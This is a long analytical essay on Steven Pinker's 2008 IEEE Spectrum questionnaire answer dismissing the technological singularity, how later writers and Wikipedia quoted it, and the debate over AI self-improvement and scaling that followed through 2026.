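# Steven Pinker's 2008 remark that there is "not the slightest reason" to believe in a singularity

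## What Pinker said in 2008, and where

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually through smarter-than-human machines, changes the world faster than people can predict or control. In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the idea called *The Singularity*. One feature collected short answers from ten scientists and technologists, including Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who studies language and writes best sellers about the mind. Asked when the singularity would occur, Pinker answered "Never, ever". He added a four-sentence comment that began "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Wikipedia's article on the singularity reproduces the whole comment.

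By 2008 people were using "singularity" for at least three ideas, which rest on different arguments. Pinker did not say which of them he was rejecting.

### Three ideas under one name

The oldest of the three comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument requires one machine past the threshold, and each generation after that must be able to improve on the last. It doesn't depend on a trend line or a particular kind of computer. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first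 ultraintelligent machine before 2000. His note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, says the paper grew out of talks, some of them to engineers at IEEE meetings in January 1963.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, emphasized instead that people cannot predict what minds greater than their own will do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called the arrival of such minds "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, because their attempts to extrapolate kept running into something unknowable. Based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because a fellow writer, Charles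 Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. In the failure Vinge described, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up".

The third idea, the one most readers in 2008 would have met, is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145*, 2011). In the questions and answers that accompany the book, he set the date at 2045.

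Kurzweil argued from exponential trends. He said the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which multiplies it by a thousand in ten years and by a million in twenty, while the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. If the ten decades of the twenty-first century count for 20, 40, 80 years of progress and so on, up to 10,240, they total 20,460, which is about the "20,000 years of progress" he promised for the century. He estimated that a machine needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to match the human brain. Supercomputers had reached 10¹⁴, and he expected a thousand dollars to buy the full amount by 2020. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, which he thought researchers would finish by the mid-2020s. Machines would then start to redesign themselves, much as in Good's argument. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation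 in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found that the 2045 date rests mostly on extrapolated hardware, together with a guess at how much computation it takes to upend society.

These ideas conflict, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2007. If a forecaster can extend a smooth curve to 2045 and describe the world at that date, then the future is neither unpredictable, as Vinge claimed, nor due for the sudden jump that Good described. An objection to one version may not apply to the others.

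### The special report

Glenn Zorpette, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, opened the magazine's report with an introduction titled *Waiting for the Rapture*. He criticized in particular the belief that people now alive will upload their minds into computers and never have to die. He traced this belief to the age-old wish to escape death, repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks", and called Kurzweil its leading spokesman. "The emperor isn't wearing anything, for heaven's sake," he wrote. He objected to careless extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience. He also found the timetable suspicious because it was always just short enough to save the people who proposed it.

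Zorpette granted the singularitarians a good deal, though. He described the brain as a powerful and very odd computer and expected machines to become conscious eventually, but he rejected the idea that this would happen within about 25 years. Pinker had a different target in his four sentences, which mention neither uploading nor immortality.

Zorpette explained that the magazine had invited half a dozen people for the articles and that, with a few exceptions, they were not on record as embracing or rejecting "singularity dogma". That may well have been true when he invited them, but the resulting articles leaned sceptical. Zorpette introduced three of the contributors (the nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold) as people who would explain where singularitarian visions are short-sighted. Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity*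 (2008) ran under a subheading that described the story of the singularity as sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. The science journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscientists have almost no idea how a brain makes a mind, and concluded that the singularity is a religious vision.

Others held views in between. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi thought that engineers would one day build a conscious machine, and they proposed testing it by asking for a concise description of what is happening in a picture. No program of the time came close to passing. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also expected machines to reach human-level intelligence, but gradually, and he doubted it would happen before 2030. They would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.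 Brooks guessed that this might take ten years or a hundred. The economist Robin Hanson set superintelligence aside and asked what happens to wages once machines with human-level intellect become cheap.

In the final contribution, Vinge stood by his 1993 claim that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, barring catastrophes. He suggested "Yes, but only briefly" as the answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans. But he had grown more careful about the argument. He accepted that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasts risks embarrassment, and held only that certain trends "at least raise the possibility" of a singularity. He also said better chips would be useful only if programmers found ways to exploit them.

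### Who asked Pinker

Pinker's answers appeared in a feature titled "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", which has no byline, although the articles around it do. Nanowerk's advance notice of 16 May, *The singularity* (2008), lists the main articles with a contact for each but omits the feature. A blogger who went through the issue two weeks later, in a post called *The Singularity* (2008), wrote only that "the Spectrum asked" the participants for their opinions.

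Pinker's remark is an answer to a questionnaire from the magazine, probably compiled by its staff. Nothing links the questions to Zorpette personally, though the remark is easy to confuse with his essay because the essay introduced the same report. It would be a mistake to present the remark as something Pinker told Zorpette in an interview or as a verdict on the essay.

### Pinker's entry

The form was short, with a line or two of biography followed by fields for the date of the singularity, the date of machine consciousness and the remaining life of Moore's law. A last field, headed "Thoughts", was for comments. Pinker answered "Never, ever" for the date of the singularity.

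Pinker said that machines are already conscious if the word means that a system routes information to where it needs it. But he said nobody will ever know whether they are conscious in the other sense, first-person experience, or the feeling of being that system. This answer is much more open than his first. He did not claim that a mind can't be made of silicon, and nothing in his entry appeals to a special property of living brains.

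Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008, Pinker expected it to hold for 10 more years. That would mean five doublings, or chips with 32 times as many transistors by 2018. He saw no singularity coming even though he expected computers to keep improving rapidly for a decade.

Under "Thoughts", after the sentence about "the slightest reason", Pinker wrote that being able to picture a future "is not evidence that it is likely or even possible". His examples were domed cities, underwater cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, all "staples of futuristic fantasies when I was a child that have never arrived". He ended by writing that "sheer processing power" is no "pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

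Pinker makes four claims of different kinds in the entry. In the opening sentence, he claims that there is no evidence for a singularity. This is weaker than "Never, ever", because things sometimes happen that nobody had any reason to expect. To conclude "never", he would need a further argument that a singularity cannot happen, and the entry does not contain one.

Pinker's sentence about imagination is a point of logic that applies to any forecast. It counts against the singularity only if its proponents offer nothing more than a vivid picture. He cites domed cities and jet packs to argue that confident visions of the future have failed before, so this one probably will too. The strength of that argument depends on how much thinking machines have in common with failed predictions such as underwater cities. Kurzweil had already responded to a version of this objection in his questions and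 answers, where he agreed that earlier futurists had made many bad predictions but said that in general they had lacked a sound theory of how technology evolves.

Only the pixie-dust sentence is about computers. In it, Pinker denies that more computing power is enough by itself. This directly challenges the hardware half of Kurzweil's argument and, less directly, Vinge's dates. It hardly affects Good's argument, in which a machine improves itself because it is skilled at designing machines, whether that skill came from fast chips or clever programming. Pinker doesn't discuss self-improvement or danger in the entry, though he took up danger in later years.

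### The other answers

By the blogger's count, only three of the ten expected a singularity within 70 years: John Casti, who builds computer simulations of complex human systems, and the software entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman. The doubters' reasons had little in common with one another or with Pinker's.

Gordon Moore, the Intel cofounder after whom Moore's law is named, wrote "I am a skeptic" but admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way." He did not expect a singularity, "at least for a long time". The reason he offered was that human development involved much more than intellect. People can manipulate things with their fingers, and Moore could not see machines reaching that level of complexity, even if they became intellectually more capable than humans. It is surprising for a sceptic to allow that possibility, since Good's argument depends on little else.

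Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and then Numenta, a company that models computer memory on the human neocortex, gave the most developed argument of the ten. He defined the singularity as intelligent machines designing further intelligent machines, with intelligence rising exponentially in a short time, and wrote that in this sense "it will never happen". He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, not only from brain size or algorithms, so a brilliant new design would still have to spend time learning about the world. He also argued that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and that these always run out eventually. A machine that improved itself would hit the same limits on the size and speed of computers as human engineers would, only a bit sooner.

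Hawkins and Pinker both answered "never", but they were ruling out different things. Hawkins expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, and denied only that the process would run away. Pinker's entry does not make clear whether he thought smarter-than-human machines were impossible, far off, or possible but not enough to set off a singularity.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and a Pulitzer Prize winner, wrote that a singularity "might happen someday", but he doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. He thought life and intelligence were far more complex than believers in a singularity suppose. If it did come, he expected the consequences to be enormous, because humans would no longer be the highest form of sentient being on the planet. He has since largely changed his mind in light of ChatGPT and other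 recent systems.

Nobody else in the feature argued from the record of failed predictions quite as Pinker did. T. J. Rodgers, the founder of Cypress Semiconductor, came closest in tone, comparing singularities to extraterrestrial life and saying that if they were there, "we would have seen it by now". Fruchterman made the most similar argument, that futurists are much better at projecting simple measures such as Moore's law than changes in human society and experience, but he still found the singularity plausible.

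## How the remark has been quoted since

Few quotations of Pinker's remark are known outside Wikipedia and the sites that copy it. The clearest is in a 2016 paper by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who quoted all four sentences with approval. Books and debates may well contain others, but the known uses are too few to call the remark widely cited.

### The first readers

Bloggers who covered the special report in June 2008 wrote mainly about its long articles. On 3 June a member of the community site MetaFilter posted *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), which recommended the pieces by Koch, Horgan, Hanson and Vinge and a poster showing who was who in "Singularityland". The post did not mention Pinker, but within about three hours commenters had made the same point about processing power. One wrote that it doesn't matter how fast a processor is if all anyone knows how to make it do is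 run Windows Vista. Another said that expecting computers to become conscious as they got more powerful was like expecting cars to become time machines as they got faster. The argument was common among technically minded sceptics, so Pinker mostly added the phrase "pixie dust".

Two days later the physicist Steve Hsu, in *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), wrote that he was confident the singularity would not happen in his lifetime. He listed Vinge, Brooks, Moore and Hofstadter among the contributors but left out Pinker. His reason was a more developed version of the same complaint, taken from Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?*. Hsu thought forecasters should ask how much computing power it would take to evolve a human brain, rather than how much it would take to simulate one, as they usually do. Evolution packed a huge amount of information about the world into genes and brains, and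 AI would somehow have to replicate that. On a very crude estimate, the prospects for AI looked poor even if Moore's law held well into the future. But Hsu agreed with a commenter that the step from monkey to human was small by comparison. If so, machines that reached the level of a monkey might reach human level soon after.

A third blogger finished the issue later that month and wrote *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008). The blogger found many of the contributors sceptical and thought their scorn was aimed at immortality, mind uploading and runaway AI, which the blogger considered emotional distractions. The blogger preferred to define the singularity as the period beyond which nobody can make accurate predictions about society, and put its start at about 2050. Pinker's "Never, ever" hardly applies to that definition, because someone can find the society of 2060 unpredictable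 without expecting any machine to become smarter than people.

In an article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, the religion scholar Robert Geraci named *IEEE Spectrum* among the outlets that spread singularity beliefs. This makes more sense as a point about publicity than about endorsement, since most contributors to the magazine's 2008 report were doubters. Nordmann, one of the singularity's critics in the report, wrote that the idea's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity" because it challenges people to confront things they thought could never come true, such as superintelligent organisms and nanorobots in the bloodstream. If he was right, even a hostile article may win the idea some converts, because it has to describe the vision to attack it.

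### Moore and Pinker as authorities

Some readers later used the questionnaire as a source of expert opinion. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford student project, argued that success with narrow systems, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, has little bearing on whether anyone can build a machine with general intelligence. It cited Gordon Moore's answer in the *IEEE Spectrum* feature in support, saying that Moore "argues" that a singularity is unlikely ever to occur. Moore had only expressed a doubt, which he admitted he could not explain.

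Walsh (2016) treated Pinker's answer similarly in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Walsh, who worked at the University of New South Wales, predicted that machines would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that they would then redesign themselves and become exponentially more intelligent, which is how he defined the singularity. He gave six arguments against it.

Walsh quoted Pinker's whole comment in support of what he called the "fast thinking dog" argument. Proponents of the singularity point out that silicon is much faster than the brain and that its advantage doubles every two years or so. Walsh replied that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess", and wrote that Pinker "put this argument eloquently".

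Only the last of the four sentences makes that argument. The other three, on the lack of evidence, the limits of imagination and the cities and vehicles that never arrived, have nothing to do with how fast a machine thinks. Walsh also acknowledged that he had adapted the dog from Vinge, so the point about speed came from a believer in the singularity. His reference list names Pinker as the sole author of "Tech luminaries address singularity", although it is a set of short answers by Pinker and nine others.

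Walsh's other arguments were ones Pinker had not made. One of the strongest, in his view, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to learn. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech, for instance, but it was people who had improved deep learning itself, with a lot of effort. Another argument is that returns may diminish. If a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains ½ in the first round of self-improvement, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on, it can improve forever without getting past 2. Walsh also asked why the human level should be a tipping point, and he pointed to limits from physics and from the difficulty of some computations. These objections are aimed at Good's intelligence explosion, which Pinker's line about processing power barely addresses.

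Researchers who responded to Walsh's paper debated his argument about the dog. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the argument without quoting Pinker and calls Walsh's overall case "far from conclusive". It lists the replies that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, or might form better mental representations and so also surpass people in the quality of its thinking. It adds that engineers might copy a human brain in software, and that speeding up the copy would be like speeding up a person, which is much more impressive than speeding up a dog. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six of Walsh's arguments. He agreed that a singularity might not happen but considered it more likely than Walsh did.

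### Mistaking the remark for a verdict on AI risk

A reader of Walsh's paper could easily think that Pinker had dismissed the dangers of AI. Walsh began with pessimists who predict that AI will put an end to jobs, to warfare "and even the human race". He quoted Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning that full artificial intelligence could end humanity, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a singularity would be an existential threat. He wrote that the possibility of a singularity had driven several commentators to make such dire predictions. Soon afterwards, he quoted Pinker's remark that there is "not the slightest reason" to believe in a singularity, from which a reader could naturally conclude that there is no need to worry about AI either.

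Pinker's four sentences do not mention danger, though, and he wrote them more than six years before the Hawking warning with which Walsh contrasted them. Walsh's own views also weaken the inference. He expected superhuman machines without any runaway growth, and he thought that even quite limited AI would probably have a large impact on war. Someone could accept all four sentences and still fear what a powerful but slowly improving system might do. Pinker did come to doubt AI catastrophe too, but he argued for that later and on different grounds.

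Wikipedia's article on the singularity could have led readers to make the same mistake in 2024. Its opening section said that Hawking and others feared superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that people were intensely debating the consequences. The next sentence listed people, including Pinker, who "dispute the plausibility" of a singularity. A hurried reader would have taken them for the other side in the debate about extinction. By December 2026, the opening no longer included the passage about extinction.

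### The Wikipedia article

Pinker's comment was in the article by 2024, though it is unclear when an editor first added it. At that point it was introduced with the words "Psychologist Steven Pinker stated in 2008". The version of 4 December 2026 instead describes him as a "linguist and cognitive scientist" who "wrote in 2008". Both versions reproduce the "Thoughts" field from the questionnaire in full and cite the *IEEE Spectrum* feature.

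Editors also cited the same feature elsewhere in the article. In December 2026, the opening section named eight prominent doubters: Paul Allen, Jeff Hawkins, John Holland, Jaron Lanier, Pinker, Theodore Modis, Gordon Moore and Roger Penrose. The feature was the source for Hawkins, Pinker and Moore. Further down, editors cited it again for Hawkins's point that computers can only get so big and so fast, and for Hofstadter's view that a singularity might come in the distant future. A reader could mistake the eight names in the opening for eight independent judgements, when three of them come from one set of short answers. The list also doesn't show that those three had quite different reasons for their doubts, or that other people who filled in the same form expected a singularity.

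In 2024 the opening section described these people as technologists and academics who "dispute" the singularity. A copy of the article on doc.surf's *technological singularity* page, stored in April 2026, still had that wording, although the text may have been older. By May 2026 Wikipedia's editors had changed it to "have historically disputed". The new tense suits Allen, Holland and Moore, who had all died by 2024. For the living, it could mean only that they stated their doubts some time ago, or it could suggest that they have since dropped them. Hofstadter has largely dropped his, and the article includes his change of mind, but it has no such note about Pinker.

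The editors did not make this change throughout the article, so the December 2026 version presents Pinker's doubt as both historical and current. A sentence further down still includes him among prominent people "who dispute the plausibility of a technological singularity".

The text around the quotation has also changed, which changes the position Pinker seems to take. In 2024 the article quoted him just after citing the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle for the view that computers cannot achieve human intelligence. This made him seem to share their view, though he had not raised that objection in the questionnaire. In December 2026 the quotation comes shortly after a passage about how much of the work on its next model Anthropic now leaves to its AI system, Claude, so an undeveloped comment from 2008 reads like a reply to events of 2026.

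Even the meaning of "singularity" has shifted. In January 2013 Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* opened by defining it as "the theoretical emergence of superintelligence through technological means", and it still had that definition in September 2014. Under that definition, anyone who rules out a singularity rules out superintelligence. By 2024 the singularity had come to mean the point at which technological growth becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible", which a person can reject while still expecting very intelligent machines. Pinker's phrase "a coming singularity" fits either definition, but Hawkins could count as a believer under the older one and a doubter under the newer one.

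### What the quotation leaves out

Pinker made the remark on a form and gave no more of his argument there. A reader who sees "wrote in 2008" might expect an essay or a book containing the rest.

Wikipedia's editors left out his "Never, ever". Without those words, he seems to take a fairly modest position that he could give up if evidence appeared. That position is easier to defend than the one he took.

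They also left out Pinker's forecast that Moore's law would hold for another ten years. A reader who sees only the line about "sheer processing power" might suppose that he expected computers to stop getting faster. The forecast shows that he would not have counted a decade of faster chips as evidence against him.

The last context that later quotations left out was the rest of the magazine. Readers in 2008 found Pinker's answer in an issue that opened with Zorpette's attack on uploading and immortality. Pinker's comparisons to domed cities and jet-pack commuting are apt there, since these too are visions of a wonderful future. Wikipedia readers first learn that the most popular version of the singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, so they will naturally read Pinker's comment as an answer to Good, though it does not address self-improvement.

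## Does the argument hold? Failed predictions and computing power

Pinker was right that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it will happen. People can imagine a city under a dome without checking what it would cost or whether physics allows it. Adding detail makes a scenario feel more believable, but each detail is another thing that could turn out to be wrong.

He used the list of failures again within months, when the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. Pinker (2009), in *If You Insist*, replied that he had little faith in anyone's ability to predict that. He repeated the examples of domed cities and nuclear-powered cars, and added meat grown in dishes, interactive television, the internet refrigerator and the "humanlike mainframe computers" from the film *2001*. This time he also explained that such forecasts fail because a technology's effects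 depend on how billions of people judge its benefits and drawbacks, such as having to call a help line about a refrigerator.

That explanation is a stronger objection to predictions about jet packs than to Good's intelligence explosion. Jet packs would become common only if millions of commuters chose to use them, whereas Good's argument requires only that one laboratory build a machine that is very good at designing machines. That machine could exist even if consumers rejected what it made.

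### A list without a failure rate

A list of failures cannot show how often forecasts fail, because it leaves out the successes. The Week's *Editor's Letter* (2011) recalls the 1964 World's Fair, where exhibits showed domed cities, jet packs and cars that drove themselves. The first two never caught on, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. The exhibitors also did not predict the internet, personal computers or wireless communication. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* credits Vannevar Bush, a senior science adviser to the American government, with describing the personal computer, hypertext and search engines in 1945, two years before the invention of the transistor. Some of Pinker's own examples of failed predictions have since come true. Shops now sell internet refrigerators, and millions of people talk to computers every day.

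Pinker's five examples from 2008 were all buildings or vehicles, so they are a poor guide to computing. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book that helps explain why. The book took six weeks to reach Quiggin, an Australian economist, by post, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes. He argued that people who work with computers see rapid change while progress elsewhere has "slowed to a crawl". Slow progress outside computing is a serious problem for Kurzweil, who also needs biotechnology and nanotechnology to transform the human body. It matters much less to Good, whose argument concerns only machines that think.

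Pinker could have found better examples in the history of AI. Good's own date of 2000 had passed, as had those of many other enthusiasts. Those failures are a good reason to distrust anyone's dates, but they don't show that a singularity will never happen.

Ten years later, in *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) made a more careful version of the argument. He observed that a probabilistic forecast isn't refuted just because the event doesn't happen. But he thought that the large number of false predictions, more than seventy in one collection, suggested that forecasters are "biased toward scaring people". This inference is reasonable for a catastrophe that has never happened, because every forecast whose deadline has passed is a miss. It is less reasonable for new technology, because some forecasts have come true and a collection of failures leaves them out.

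### Arguments from mechanism

Good also supported his prediction with an argument about machines that design better machines. To answer it, a sceptic has to say which step fails. Perhaps machines can't become good enough at design, or perhaps each improvement is harder to find than the last. The failed predictions of domed cities don't help settle whether either objection is right.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that AI progress has no natural stopping point at the human level. When computers take over a mental task, they usually go on to do it far better than people. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is a selected success, just as Pinker's examples were selected failures, and it has fixed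 rules and a clear winner. But it involves machines doing mental work, so it is more relevant than Pinker's example of jet packs.

Pinker later objected to arguments from mechanism too. In a passage posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, probably from emails he exchanged with the political writer Richard Hanania, he complained that people discussing AI as an existential threat ignore knowledge from "outside the theater of the imagination" and build a chain of abstract reasoning on a couple of assumptions. This is a better objection than the failed predictions, because a long chain of reasoning can be unlikely to hold even when each step is probably right. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. But a 33% chance would still be far more than "the slightest reason" to believe the conclusion.

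### "Not the slightest reason" and "Never, ever"

Pinker's opening sentence is a claim about the evidence available in June 2008. That evidence was weak, since nobody knew how to build a machine with general abilities and the best programs handled only narrow tasks. But computers had kept getting faster, and Good had at least described a mechanism, so there was some reason to believe in a singularity, even if a reader could find it unconvincing.

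Because "never, ever" has no deadline, no number of years without a singularity could confirm the forecast, although a single singularity would refute it. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, took a more cautious position after reading Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he allowed that people might build superintelligent AIs within a century and called this "not quite so likely as commonly supposed". He could become more or less confident as evidence came in, and by 2022 he was arguing against Pinker.

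### Intelligence as a collection of gadgets

The line about pixie dust became the basis of Pinker's later view of AI. He first explained that view in full in *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt from *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He rejected the idea that intelligence is "a miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem and called it "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue particular goals. "Understanding does not obey Moore's Law," he wrote, because people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and a faster algorithm can't do the testing.

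In the same passage, Pinker acknowledged that the AI systems of the 2010s could caption photographs, recognize speech and win at Go. He credited these advances to "the brute-force power of faster chips and bigger data", with little contribution from a better understanding of intelligence. He thought the results were brittle. One program, for example, captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. He expected such programs to improve but saw "no signs of foom", a nickname for explosive self-improvement.

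Pinker also addressed self-improvement, which he had left out in 2008. He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI with a design for a faster chip would still need someone to manufacture it. Chip factories need energy, special equipment, imported materials and time. This is a strong argument against an overnight intelligence explosion, but a weaker one against an AI that improves its own software, since better software can run on existing chips.

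### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In June 2022 Pinker and Aaronson debated scaling, which means making AI models more capable by giving them more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The exchange, published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), began with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could write fluent prose but made silly mistakes. Pinker admitted that GPT-3's abilities had refuted his intuitions, but he doubted that larger versions would stop making such mistakes, because he thought huge training sets could at best compensate for lacking a model of the world.

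Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, a basketball strategy that is clever for a team that wants to win is stupid for a team that wants to lose. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that people will build "just better and better gadgets", with no singularity. One commenter, Andrew Gauthier, replied that Pinker was confusing a strategy with the system that produces it, since the same player can work out how to win under different rules and can also drive a car.

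Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, so he imagined an AI that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, because at that speed a year of thought takes about nine hours and a decade less than four days. If thousands of such minds worked together, Aaronson argued, they would soon dominate intellectual life. Whether anyone can build them is then an engineering question.

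Pinker replied that Einstein was not a genius in many other areas, such as world politics. He also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a faster search does not get much further. For example, if each extra symbol doubles the number of theories, a machine a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten symbols longer, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Progress depends on knowing where to look. Experiments also take time, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold".

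Aaronson replied that his example already included Einstein's skill at finding shortcuts through all those theories, and that he had added the speed afterwards. This answers the mathematical point well, but not the one about experiments. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, partly addressed experiments by arguing that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have found it 43 years early without waiting for new data. Nobody knows how many such discoveries are available today. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher who shared Pinker's doubts, added that a mediocre scientist at a thousand times the speed would probably just write thousands of mediocre papers.

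The computer scientist Boaz Barak noted that a model ten times larger is usually somewhat better, but not ten times better. Training costs at the time grew with the square of a model's size, so a model 100 times larger would cost 10,000 times as much to train. He expected progress from scale alone to be less abrupt than progress from new ideas. His figures support Pinker's claim that more computing power does not magically solve every problem, but they also show that spending more on it usually produced a somewhat better model.

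### Is there one thing to scale?

The writer Sarah Constantin then pointed out that Pinker has long defended *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is awkward for his position, because if general intelligence is real enough to measure in people, perhaps machines could have more of it.

Aaronson (2022) published Pinker's reply in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a supercar. He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and recognize but nobody should expect to encounter. Aaronson pointed out that the human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on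 very little energy, and that it didn't evolve to do algebraic number theory. He argued that it would be surprising if such a brain were close to the physical limit.

Hanania raised the opposite worry in his emails with Pinker. He suggested that debates about *g* had led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence that extends across species and to machines.

Pinker held to his view after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he called the idea of artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle nearly any intellectual task, "incoherent". He expected that devices would probably always beat humans at some challenges and not at others. For 25 years he had opened his introductory psychology course by showing that the best AI lacked common sense, and he had feared that ChatGPT would ruin the lecture.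 But when he asked whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., was alive at noon, it answered that nobody had specified this. He said of the technology's future, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve."

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, used this record against Pinker in October 2026. Pinker had just restated his position in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but he saw no good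 argument that it will do so just below the human level.

Alexander is clearly right about the specific predictions. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus showed that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. Pinker doubted that scaling would fix such blunders, but GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander goes too far in suggesting that Pinker expected each model to be the last improvement, since Pinker said in both 2018 and 2023 that the systems would get better. Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement is harder to judge. Alexander set it beside a chart of rapid progress since 2023, but the length of the tasks a system completes can grow exponentially while its test scores rise slowly.

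Alexander also questioned the idea of separate gadgets. Researchers have found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts. Pinker could reply that developers give each new model more data and computing power, which would improve many separate abilities at once. That may be true, but it doesn't help his argument much, because people can use the pattern to predict what the next model can do, whatever causes it.

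The argument is still not a proof, because a series can rise forever without passing a fixed limit, as in Walsh's example of shrinking gains. Alexander's argument therefore depends on the claim that the limit isn't near the human level, and Aaronson's point about the birth canal is the best support for it. Even if that claim is right, it shows only that superintelligence is likely to be possible, not that machines will improve themselves at an explosive rate.

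Pinker had not changed his position by late November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, the writer Hollis Robbins (2026) gave him a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir" in his latest essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Douglas Hofstadter, who in 2008 doubted that a singularity would come within two centuries, reacted very differently to the same systems. In the emails that led to the 2022 debate, he was still more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but Aaronson reported that Hofstadter was already "terrified" of how powerful its successors would become. After ChatGPT and other advances, Hofstadter came to expect dramatic technological change soon.

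Hofstadter's change of mind is informative because his original doubt rested on the complexity of intelligence, much as Pinker's later arguments did. He had thought that machines would need something far more complicated to do what they began to do. Still, one person's change of mind doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. Pinker was surprised too, but he kept his theory of intelligence and concluded that his intuitions about large networks had been poor.

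### The evidence of 2026

Alexander pointed out in his letter that an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. This was the most striking result for the believers, and it counts heavily against Pinker's doubts about what larger language models could do. It is weaker evidence against his point about experiments, because mathematicians don't need particle accelerators or clinical trials. It supports the first step in Good's argument, that machines can outdo people at difficult intellectual work, but it doesn't show that they can design better machines at an accelerating rate.

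Anthropic's use of its own AI system, Claude, bears more directly on that. In March 2026 Claude handled 1% of the steps in developing the next model, and by November it did most or all of the work for more than 25% of them. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company predicted that AI itself would bring about "dramatically accelerated AI progress", which it called "imminent". People are handing over more of the work, as Good's argument requires, but that does not by itself mean faster progress. If each advance is harder than the last, even a lot of useful work by AI might only keep progress steady.

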